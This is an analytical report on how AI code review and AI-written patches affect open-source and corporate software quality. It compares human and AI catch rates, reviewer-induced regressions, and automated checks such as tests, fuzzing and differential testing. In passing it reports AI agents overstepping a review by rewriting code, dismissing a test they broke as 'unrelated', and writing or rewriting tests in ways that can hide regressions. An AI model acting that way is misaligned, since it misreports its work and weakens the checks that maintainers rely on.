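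The disagreement over accuracy also stems from which reports had been checked. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% real findings covers only the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Of 34 reports to curl that Stenberg had published, curl rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine. VulnCheck links these reports to Anthropic's new scanning service, which leaves the checking to maintainers. The two results are compatible and suggest that skipping outside review moves much of the work onto volunteers.

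KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its post with an advertisement. KIberblick also has an interest, since it runs a small AI search for flaws. It checks every finding before reporting it, and says that projects have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft took a similar approach, reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Checking findings first saves maintainers' time, but somebody still has to do it, and Anthropic is already short of people for that.

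### Delays after the patch

A patch doesn't protect users until it reaches them. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) discusses "backport gaps", Nisimi's term for security fixes that a project has added to its main code but not to a released version. Until the release, the public fix may even help attackers.

Applications built from many open-source components take longer still to patch. Each component needs its own patch and release, one after another, according to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), which summarizes an article written for the Association for Computing Machinery. If a flaw is in a library that a second library uses, the application may have to wait for new releases of both.

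AI could write many of the missing patches. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It explained that these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. If each Glasswing report came with an AI patch, maintainers would spend less time writing fixes but would have thousands of patches to review.

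### Did faster fixing break Windows?

Microsoft has staff to fix its own products, and it has recently fixed far more flaws than usual. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the company's 13 October release beat the record of nearly 1,000 fixes set the month before, which was about ten times the usual number. If haste causes regressions, they might show up in these releases.

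Both releases broke things. Harper (2026), in *Microsoft Issues Emergency Windows Fix After Patch Tuesday Chaos*, reports that Microsoft released 974 fixes in September and had to follow them with an emergency update. Abdullahi (2026), in *Microsoft Rushes Emergency Windows 11 Patches After Record Patch Tuesday*, reports that the September release caused problems with Remote Desktop (which lets people use a computer from elsewhere), Hyper-V (which runs virtual machines), Linux virtual machines and USB audio. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft rushes out emergency Windows updates after September patch breaks Remote Desktop*, also attributes these bugs to the security update.

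In October, a Windows 11 update stopped some companies' computers from signing in to their networks. An administrator posting as Supply-PWC (2026) reported on the day of the release, in *KB5127648 breaks WPA2-Enterprise*, that the problem affected computers from several manufacturers and that uninstalling the update restored the connection immediately. Other administrators reported the same, and some had trouble with wired networks too. *I found the Registry fix for Windows 11's enterprise Wi-Fi problem* (Huculak, 2026) describes a change to Windows settings that may restore access without removing the update.

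These were clearly regressions, but none of the reports establishes that AI wrote the faulty code. Microsoft credits AI with finding many of the flaws, and Krebs only presumes that AI also wrote many of the patches. The reports also don't show that Microsoft tested less carefully because it was in a hurry.

They don't show an unusually high regression rate either. At the human baseline of 5%, the 974 fixes in September would have caused about 49 regressions. News reports named four affected features, but one faulty change or several might have caused those problems. Regressions that affected few people probably didn't make the news, so the true number could be much higher than four. Without similar counts for earlier, smaller releases, two bad months can't show whether the rate has changed.

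The size of the releases also creates a problem for customers. Companies often test updates before installing them widely, in case a fix disrupts other software, and Krebs reports that the recent releases are straining the teams that do this. Longer testing leaves a company exposed to the flaws for longer, but a company that installs the update immediately may lose its Wi-Fi, and uninstalling the update would also remove the security fixes.

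One response is to apply the most urgent fixes first. Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-October. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Krebs that only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared that year in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use, and advised companies to patch those first. Attackers may start using others later, so companies can't ignore the rest, but they may have time to test many of those fixes properly.

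## What human and AI reviewers catch

Long queues would matter less if reviewers, or the AI tools they use, still caught most faults. The share they catch is hard to measure in a real project because nobody knows how many faults the submitted patches contained. Researchers therefore plant faults and count how many of them reviewers find, or collect bugs that were discovered later and test whether a reviewer would have spotted them.

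### How many faults people find

One of the highest figures comes from Michael Fagan, who reported in 1976 that inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing began, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026). These inspections were much slower than a modern review. A small team prepared, met under a trained moderator and worked through written checklists, and no code moved on until someone had verified every correction. Later researchers found that people discovered most defects while preparing alone, so the meetings added little. Most projects have since dropped this procedure, so 80% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

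*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent experiment in which 29 developers reviewed 12 small Java and Python programs containing 48 planted faults. Developers who worked without AI found a median of 50% of the faults. But only about 14 of the 48 affected what a program did, such as one that made a number converter use base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, which need base 16. The rest made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it, so 50% is not a catch rate for regressions.

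The 72 recorded reviews took over 50 hours in total, or about 40 minutes each, for programs averaging 250 lines. At that pace, DataFusion's maintainers would need another 20 hours of reviewing a week to stop their queue from growing by 30 pull requests a week. They could read faster, but the experiment didn't vary reading speed, so we can't tell from it how many more faults they would miss.

There is better evidence on how the size of a change affects review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies of human reviewers, which found that people review large changes less effectively and that a smaller share of their comments are useful. Changes that mix several purposes are also harder to review, and faults that involve code outside the change, like the missed file in the earlier kernel example, are harder to catch.

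### Comments that steer the reviewer

Tufano and colleagues also tested whether AI comments help. They asked each developer to review one program without help, one with a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4), and one with a list of all the planted faults. The researchers had written this list themselves but told the developers it came from an AI tool.

| Help given | Planted faults found (median) | Issues reported (average) | Different lines commented on |
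|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 7.7 | 484 |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 11.8 | 371 |
| List of all planted faults | 100% | 9.6 | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews had already pointed out 42% of the planted faults on average. If the developers had searched as thoroughly as they did without help, the combined rate should have been about 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58). Instead it stayed at 50%, because they concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had flagged and found few other planted faults. They reported more issues overall, but most of the extra ones were minor.

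Even the complete list saved no time, because the developers still had to check each comment against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has written their own. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, and a better one would flag more of the faults. But if reviewers look only at the code the AI flags, they are more likely to miss any faults it overlooks.

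### Sashiko

The best-known AI reviewer in open source is Sashiko, which Google engineers built for the Linux kernel. They released it in March 2026, according to Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch “Sashiko” For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026), and it reviews every patch sent to the kernel's main mailing list. Gushchin and Brewer explain in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (2026) that review, not code generation, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects, so better coding agents alone don't speed up development.

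The system's documentation, Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, lists 11 stages:

1. Work out the purpose of the patch and look for flaws in its design.
2. Check that the code does what the description claims and has no undocumented side effects.
3. Follow the code's execution, looking for logic errors and unhandled failures.
4. Check that it releases memory and other resources correctly.
5. Look for deadlocks and other concurrency bugs.
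6. Look for security holes.
7. Check how drivers communicate with hardware.
8. Merge duplicate concerns.
9. Compare the concerns with the reasons for dismissing them, and keep those that survive a check against the code.
10. Verify what remains, remove false alarms and estimate severity.
11. Write the findings up as an email reply.

Stage 2 targets the kind of change that slipped through in Sasha Levin's AI-written patch, which removed a marker without mentioning it.

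To test Sashiko, its developers took the latest 1,000 kernel commits with "Fixes:" tags, which name the earlier commit that caused a bug. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs. In the documentation, the developers put the false alarm rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and say most of the false alarms were debatable. They also warn that Sashiko may find different bugs when it reviews the same patch again.

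Reviewers had approved all the faulty patches in this test, so the documentation describes Sashiko as "in some sense" already above the human level. The test can't support that, because it leaves out every bug that people had stopped. Take two invented projects:

```text
                               Strict reviewers   Lax reviewers
Bugs in submitted patches           1,000             1,000
Stopped by people                     900               100
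Merged and fixed later                100               900
Found by Sashiko in the test           54               482
Sashiko's score                       54%               54%
```

Sashiko gets the same score whether people catch 90% of the bugs or 10%. A test of only bugs that people caught and Sashiko missed would be just as one-sided, because people would score 100% and Sashiko 0%.

The score suggests that adding Sashiko to human review could have kept about half of these bugs from reaching users, if developers had acted on all its correct findings. But this assumes that people review as carefully as before. If the strict project replaced its reviewers with Sashiko, and Sashiko caught 54% of all the bugs, 460 would escape instead of 100.

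The sample may also favour AI. AI tools may have been the first to find some of the 1,000 bugs, and those are presumably easier for an AI reviewer to spot.

On LWN, a reader called iabervon warned that Sashiko could make the kernel worse if developers changed correct code in response to convincing false alarms. Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, replied that in their experience Sashiko had never been wrong when it flagged something as a bug that had to be fixed, though its less certain comments were of lower quality. If only one finding in five is false, real findings outnumber false alarms four to one, so the harm is unlikely to cancel out the benefit unless the real findings are trivial or developers often botch the fixes.

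### Bugs that people caught and bugs they missed

Yang and colleagues built a test that avoids Sashiko's one-sided sample. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects, half caught by reviewers before merging and half discovered afterwards. An AI agent reviewed each original change without being told it contained a bug. A bug counted as found if it appeared among the agent's five most important comments.

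| Model | Bugs people had caught | Bugs people had missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |

Every model did worse on the bugs that people had missed, so bugs that are hard for people tend to be hard for AI too. But the best model found nearly two thirds of them, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. It also missed a fifth of the bugs that people had caught, so a project that dropped human review would miss those bugs.

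Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, against 50% for people alone. The 50% reflects their choice to sample 500 bugs that human reviewers caught and 500 that they missed, not a measured catch rate. They say their collection process turned up similar numbers of both, but those numbers depended on their sampling limits and filters, and neither group includes bugs that nobody has discovered. They get 82.1% by adding the half that people caught to the agent's share, which is 64.2% of the missed half. This also assumes that people would review just as carefully with an agent's help.

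The agents were worse at reviewing bug fixes than new features. After adjusting for size and other factors, Yang and colleagues found that the agents' odds of catching a bug were 0.52 times as high in bug fixes. If an agent caught 70% of the bugs in new features, it would catch about 55% in comparable fixes. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agents focus on whether the fix is plausible and pay less attention to what else it might break.

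Like people, the agents were less likely to catch bugs in larger changes. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large private codebases at one company, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the diff.

Across the six large frontier models tested, 95.6% of the agents' reviews opened the file containing the bug, but only 56.2% identified the bug. The agents spent most of their time reading and searching, and only 8% of their steps ran code. In one case from Selenium, a browser-testing tool, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what it was supposed to do. The maintainer who trusted Levin's description made a similar mistake.

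This test doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and the researchers checked only whether any of them described the known bug. The others could have identified real problems or wasted the author's time.

### What projects do with AI suggestions

Developers' responses give some idea of how useful the comments are. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects between 2022 and 2025. For suggestions that included replacement code, it checked whether a later commit made the line more similar to the suggested version.

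| Reviewer | Suggestions | Adopted | Number adopted (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25,673 | 56.5% | 14,500 |
| AI agents | 88,011 | 16.6% | 14,600 |

The AI agents contributed about as many adopted suggestions as people did, but authors received six AI suggestions for each one they adopted, compared with fewer than two from people. The AI comments were also longer, averaging 29.6 tokens (words or parts of words) per line of code, against 4.1 for people reviewing human-written code.

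Some of the 83% of AI suggestions that developers didn't adopt still pointed to real problems. Zhong and colleagues read 383 rejected AI suggestions that had drawn a reply. The suggestion was incorrect in 28.7% of cases, but in 24.0% the developer fixed the problem another way. Most AI comments received no reply, and these percentages may not apply to them. Developers may also adopt human suggestions more readily because they need the reviewer's approval to merge.

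The researchers compared 111 code metrics before and after 3,382 adopted suggestions. The changes in six metrics differed significantly between AI and human suggestions. Four of the six measured cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through a piece of code. AI suggestions raised it by about 0.1 on average, or one extra branch for every ten suggestions, while human suggestions hardly changed it. AI suggestions also added twice as many statements, 0.216 against 0.108.

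More complex code is usually harder to maintain, but these increases are small and may be worthwhile. The clean fix to `show_report` also adds a branch to check whether the report exists. The study didn't track whether the adopted suggestions caused regressions.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, which covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests, found that some ways of using AI agents were associated with faster decisions but not with better review quality.

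### When review breaks working code

An AI reviewer can do more damage if another agent carries out its suggestions automatically. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent wrote a patch, a second reviewed it, and a third, the "fixer", responded to the review. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems, and hidden tests scored the code before and after the fixer's changes.

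On average, review and fixing did not significantly change the scores, which stayed the same in more than 70% of trials. Some patches improved. In one task from Ansible, a server-management tool, the original patch had failed one of 23 tests, and every version of the fixer corrected it.

Imbue also ran the process on 15 patches that already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues with eight, mostly asking for more tests, and the fixer broke one of them. One failure in 15 is about 7%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 30%.

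In one example, Claude Opus correctly repaired how the web browser qutebrowser read colour values. The reviewer asked only for more tests. The fixer, running on the weaker Claude Sonnet, added them but also rewrote the rounding. An existing test then failed, and the fixer dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes.

Long explanations made Sonnet's changes larger. Imbue gave the fixers either the full review comments or short summaries, and counted the lines they changed:

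| Fixer | Average, full comments | Average, summaries | Largest change, full comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 11 | 9 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet | 46 | 19 | 343 |

In another Ansible task, a reviewer reported a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. With the summary, Sonnet fixed all three by changing four lines. With the full comments, it restructured eight files, and the number of tests passed, out of 17, fell from 16 to 8.

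Imbue originally told the fixer to fix the issues identified, then changed the instruction to let it skip any issue it wasn't confident it could fix safely. Every version of the new instruction reduced Sonnet's unnecessary changes and eliminated its worst regressions, while Opus behaved much as before. Imbue recommends leaving the skipped issues to people.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found more damage when the reviewer had no such choice. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed both sets without running the code, and had to return a final program even if nothing needed changing.

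| Author | Reviewer | Failing programs repaired | Working programs broken | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4%, 91.4% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4%, 82.8% |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6%, 89.7% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6%, 84.5% |

Codex broke 12% of Claude's working programs while reviewing them, in one case by replacing a correct method with a faulty one. Review helped when the original programs were often wrong, but had no effect or made the programs worse when they were mostly right. The problems were self-contained, and a reviewer that could run tests would probably have caught some of the errors Codex introduced.

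Such damage usually begins when a reviewer objects to correct code. Jin and Chen (2026) reported in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that AI models often do this, especially when asked to explain and fix the code as well as judge it. The effect now looks much smaller. Farrag (2026) repeated the study in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* and found that the checking code had never run the tests for one benchmark. With corrected labels, AI reviewers rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix the code.

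Even a reviewer that wrongly rejects 5.9% of sound patches can produce many false alarms if most patches are sound. If 5 of every 100 patches contained a regression, it would reject about 5.6 of the 95 sound ones, so more than half of its rejections would be wrong even if it caught every regression.

### Does a model miss its own mistakes?

A model that reviews its own patch may miss a fault because of the same misunderstanding that caused it. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work.

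The results from Xiang and colleagues don't show a large blind spot. Codex repaired 21 of its own 33 failing programs and Claude repaired 26 of them, but Claude was the stronger model anyway. Each model repaired three of Claude's ten failing programs. With so few failures, a moderate blind spot could have gone unnoticed.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a larger advantage in using a different model for the second review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

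GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. But on code alone, Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on a measure combining errors found with false alarms. Song couldn't verify the records of Claude's reviews against the model's original output.

The errors had been planted deliberately and, according to the run logs, Claude planted them in separate sessions. They therefore didn't come from Claude misunderstanding a task, which is where a shared blind spot would matter most.

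Different models also miss many of the same errors. In Song's experiment, Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. If their misses had been unrelated, together they should have found about 96, but they found 85. Yang and colleagues got a similar result when they combined three reviews of each change. Using three different models was no better than using GPT-5.6 Sol three times:

| Reviews combined | Bugs people had caught | Bugs people had missed |
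|---|---|---|
| One by GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Three by GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.0% | 53.6% |
| Three by different models | 66.8% | 52.8% |

A second model therefore seems worth trying as a reviewer if it is at least as capable as the author, but it is not an independent check. Multiplying the two models' miss rates would understate the combined miss rate.

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Anthropic's Claude Code team, and one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) explains that the team looks for the minimum human review time that doesn't increase reverts or incidents. But both can come long after a merge. In Li and Paxson's sample of security fixes, the median regressive fix went 33 days before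 its next commit, so a team that cut review too far could merge faulty changes for weeks before reverts or incidents increased.

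## What automatic checks catch

Human and AI reviewers mostly judge a patch by reading it. Automatic checks run the patched program, so they can reveal faults that look harmless in the code. But each check covers only part of what the program does, so it misses regressions elsewhere.

### Existing tests

The easiest check is to run the tests a project already has, but these can miss many faulty patches. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026), the Northwestern University study described earlier, the projects' existing tests stopped only 6 of Claude Opus 4.7's 112 patches. Adding the tests that maintainers had written for the real fix raised the number of failures to 44.

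Of those 44 patches, 33 had stopped the original crash, so they would have passed a check of only the reported problem. Not all 33 are regressions, because the maintainers' tests also reject incomplete fixes and patches that depart from the intended design.

An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, did slightly better on the existing tests (97.3% of its patches passed, against 94.6%) but much worse once the maintainers' new tests were included (43.8% against 60.7%). Passing the existing tests is therefore weak evidence that a patch is sound.

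### Choosing which tests to run

A large project's full test suite can take too long to run after every edit. If an agent runs only the tests nearest the changed file, it misses code elsewhere that depends on that file. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, present a tool that lists the tests a change could affect. It works in four steps:

1. Read the project's Python files and record which functions call each other and which files import each other.
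2. Link tests to code, mainly by name, so that `test_reports.py` goes with `reports.py`.
3. Score each test by how closely it is linked to the changed code.
4. Save the links in a text file. After writing a fix, the agent searches this file, runs the tests it finds and repairs anything it has broken.

TDAD's default formula gives a score of 0.97 to a test that directly checks the changed code, about 0.66 to one that reaches it through a chain of calls, and 0.49 to one that only imports the changed file. In the earlier `show_report` example, SWE-bench's grader skipped `test_permissions.py`, which contains the test for the ownership check. TDAD could list that file because it imports `reports.py`, and an agent that ran it would find the security hole.

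Alonso and colleagues tried the tool on 100 SWE-bench Verified problems with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model. They compared it with no help and with instructions to write tests before code:

| | No help | Test-first instructions | Instructions and test list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Share of existing tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
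| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 (30.2%) | 25 (33.3%) | 25 (33.3%) |

The list cut the share of broken tests by 70%, but about as many patches broke something as before. Two problems in Astropy, an astronomy library, account for 390 of the 407 fewer failures. On one, the unaided agent broke all 322 tests and the agent with the list broke 12. On the other, the unaided agent broke all 80 and the agent with the list submitted no patch. Without these two problems, the share of broken tests is 1.8% for the unaided agent and 1.7% for the agent with the list.

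The list may therefore prevent an occasional disaster without making ordinary patches safer. The 6.08% is a share of tests, not patches, so it can't be compared with the human baseline of about 5%.

No patch both fixed its bug and broke one of the grader's tests, so a project that confirmed each fix worked would have rejected all of these regressions anyway. In a second trial, on 25 problems with another small model, the list raised the number of fixes from six to eight, and no patch broke a test with or without it. Alonso and colleagues didn't run significance tests or try leading models, which may already be better at finding the relevant tests.

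### Tests written with the patch

Agents often include tests with their patches. In *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AIDev and found that the share that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Much of the increase came from Codex, whose share rose from 31% in May to 58% in July, while Devin's stayed at around a third.

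The share of bug-fix pull requests that included tests ranged from 27% for Cursor to 46% for GitHub Copilot. Haque and colleagues didn't compare agents with people. They also didn't assess the tests, so a pull request counts even if its tests check nothing useful.

A test by the patch's author can also repeat the author's mistake. If an agent treats empty reports as missing, it may write a test that expects this:

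```python
def test_empty_report():
    reports["draft"] = Report(owner="ana", text="")
    assert show_report("ana", "draft") == "Not found"
```

The faulty patch passes. Worse, the test now protects the regression, because anyone who later restores the old behaviour will make it fail.

Agents can also change existing tests. Le and colleagues describe an agent that repaired a security hole in Fiber, a web framework, and rewrote an existing test to cover the new code. The fix was correct, but the same kind of edit could hide a regression by removing the test that would have caught it. A project can guard against this by running the original tests on the patched code and asking the patch's author to justify each failure.

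### Replaying the exploit

A project can check a security fix by giving the patched program the input that triggered the flaw. Le and colleagues ran each input ten times because some flaws appear only with particular timing. This check catches patches that leave the known attack working, but it isn't designed to catch regressions. A patch that disables the whole feature would pass, and so would the fragile fixes in 1Password's experiment, which block only one attack.

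Replay needs a working exploit and a copy of the software that builds and runs. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for security patches, describes this as a lot of work to set up. In about 80% of cases, an AI model that judged patches by reading them agreed with the results of running them. It sometimes rejected a good patch because the code looked different from the official fix.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing runs a program on many varied inputs, often made by altering known ones, to find those that crash it. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to make the benchmark described earlier harder to pass. For each exploit, the researchers spent ten minutes generating variants that followed the exploit's route through the program before branching off, then ran an ordinary fuzzer for another ten minutes. The variants produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with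 4 from the ordinary fuzzer.

These are the results for the three best agents:

| Agent | Stopped the original exploit | Stopped the variants too | Preserved other behaviour | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |

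Fuzzing showed that 16% to 22% of these agents' patches were incomplete fixes that stopped the original exploit but not its variants. Fuzzing can also catch regressions that make the program crash on an input it used to handle, but only 4.3% of patches failed that check, averaged over all 11 agents tested. Most of the damage to other behaviour was wrong output, which fuzzing for crashes can't detect.

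### Comparing behaviour before and after

Differential testing runs the same inputs through two versions of a program and reports where the results differ. It can catch regressions that never cause a crash. Applied to the three faulty `show_report` patches, the methods complement each other, provided the inputs include the relevant requests:

| Check | Incomplete fix | Fix that hides empty reports | Fix that drops the ownership check |
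|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the blank name | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Fuzzing for crashes | Caught | Passes | Passes |
| Comparing with the old version | Passes | Caught | Caught |

The comparison misses the incomplete fix because a deleted report crashes both versions.

Differential testing can't separate regressions from intended changes on its own, because a fix is supposed to change what the program does. If a user could open their own report before a patch and gets "not found" after it, the test can't show whether the patch's author intended that. Benchmarks avoid this problem by comparing each AI patch with a correct fix, but a project that is still looking for a fix has nothing to compare against. Differential testing therefore works better in benchmarks than it would in ordinary use.

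Meta (2025) combined fuzzing and differential testing in AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. In the 2025 results, which are now dated, about 60% of attempts on the 113 simpler tasks produced a patch that compiled and stopped the crash, but only 5% to 11% also passed ten minutes of fuzzing and the comparison with the human fix.

Meta also had security experts read 44 patches that had passed the fuzzing, and they judged 39 to be wrong. Differential testing had rejected 32 of those 39 (82%) and none of the five correct patches. Five is too few to establish how often it would reject a correct patch.

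AutoPatchBench compares the values of variables inside the program. Shen and colleagues argue that this can reject good patches, since two correct programs can reach the same result by different routes. They compare the final output instead, and also run the project's tests. On average, 24.5% of patches failed the output comparison and 20.1% failed the project's tests. In Le and colleagues' study, only 5% failed the project's tests. Shen and colleagues tested several weaker agents and deliberately chose bugs whose cause was far from the crash.

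For Codex, 81.7% of patches stopped every variant of the exploit and 59.2% passed every check. So about 28% of the patches that seemed to fix the vulnerability failed on other behaviour, compared with 46% in 1Password's experiment. The 28% isn't purely a regression rate, because comparing a patched program with a corrected one also exposes errors that existed before the patch.

Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. mruby packed a function's arguments incorrectly, which made later code crash. The developers corrected the packing. The AI agent instead added a check just before the crash, so some calls now stop safely, but others still run with the wrong arguments. The agent's patch is an incomplete fix, but it doesn't necessarily introduce a regression.

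### Patches that pass every check

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested systems that find and patch security vulnerabilities without human help. For the 2025 final, the organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in open-source software. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, also gave these vulnerabilities to two simpler agents and had experts read every patch that compiled, stopped the exploit and passed the project's tests.

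The experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46%). Some were incomplete, and others broke something. One gave the edges of images the wrong colours. Another changed relative links to absolute ones when unpacking an archive. A third caused a memory leak by removing the instruction that released a block of memory.

Among the more accurate finalists, 16% to 21% of patches were wrong. These teams tended to replay several exploits, fuzz the patched program or have an AI model criticise the patch. One team that fuzzed each patch for five minutes submitted no wrong patches, but according to the analysis this was partly due to strict filtering and to which vulnerabilities the team happened to patch.

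Newer models have reduced the problem. For Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), members of the winning team repeated the test in February with ten combinations of agent and model. The best combinations correctly patched about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier analysis. Even so, 20% to 40% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong, depending on the combination.

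The team analysed all 145 wrong patches and found that 55 had altered or broken normal behaviour. The other common faults were treating the symptom (38) and adding too weak a safeguard (28). If the mix was similar for every combination, the share of patches that passed the checks but caused a regression was:

```text
Best combinations:      20% × 55/145 = 7.6%
Weakest combinations:   40% × 55/145 = 15.2%
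```

This figure is one of the more useful for estimating what reaches a reviewer, because most projects run similar checks before anyone reads a patch. But it applies only to security fixes and to models from early 2026.

Team Atlanta also tried having an AI model choose among several agents' patches for the same flaw. With three candidates, the model's choices were usually at least as good as the best single agent's patches. The team thinks a root-cause fix stands out next to a clumsier one. This method requires generating three patches for every one used, but it needs no extra tests.

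### Tests meant to fail

Meta has a way of dealing with intended changes, which is to ask the author. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that writes temporary tests for each risky change before it is merged:

1. An AI model reads the change and its description, and lists ways that the work could go wrong.
2. The system makes copies of the old code, each containing one of those mistakes.
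3. It writes tests that pass on the old code but fail on the faulty copies.
4. It runs the tests on the real change. If one fails, the change has altered some behaviour that the old code had.

Meta's system produced a failing test for 7.9% of changes, about twice the rate of a simpler version that skipped the list of risks. Most of the failures came from intended changes or faulty tests, so Meta filters them with fixed rules and AI models, which cuts the number people have to examine by about 70%.

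In September and October 2025, the researchers sent 41 engineers a short message asking whether a change in behaviour was intentional. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. The other 33 messages were false alarms, but engineers said these took only a few minutes to dismiss.

This is good evidence that the method prevents some damage, but its catch rate is unknown because nobody knows how many faulty changes produced no warning. Generating the tests takes a lot of computing power, so Meta runs the system overnight on spare capacity and only for changes it considers high-risk.

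### Risk scores

Meta's Diff Risk Score uses an AI model to estimate how likely a code change is to cause an incident in the live service (Meta, 2025). The company uses the score to let safe changes through at times when it would once have halted all of them.

Teams can also use the score to send a change to a more experienced reviewer. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5% at Meta (*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*). In one group, the system added a reviewer who knew the code. It also warned authors who tried to merge without approval, though they could override the warning by giving a reason.

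The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. The lower scores don't necessarily mean fewer regressions, because authors may have made their changes safer or merely changed features that raise the model's risk score.

Amazon's video service has tested a similar idea against real incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, by Kurup, Suh and colleagues, reports that about 5% of the changes the service released led to an incident serious enough for a formal review. The best model had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.79. If 50 of 1,000 changes were dangerous, it would flag about 42 changes, 39 of them dangerous, and miss the other 11 dangerous ones.

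When asked to judge the changes directly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught nearly as many dangerous ones, but it would have flagged about 250 changes in total, giving reviewers far more work. Code complexity was also a better sign of danger than the number of lines changed, so limiting patch size may not prevent many incidents.

The real accuracy is probably lower than these figures. The researchers used cross-validation, which can train a model on later changes and test it on earlier ones. They also had only 149 dangerous changes in their data, and they counted regressions too minor for a formal review as safe.

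### The dispute over Amazon's sign-off rule

A simpler rule is to require senior approval for every AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon adopted such a rule for junior and mid-level engineers in March 2026, after four serious incidents hit its shopping site in one week.

Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement. In its published reply, Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

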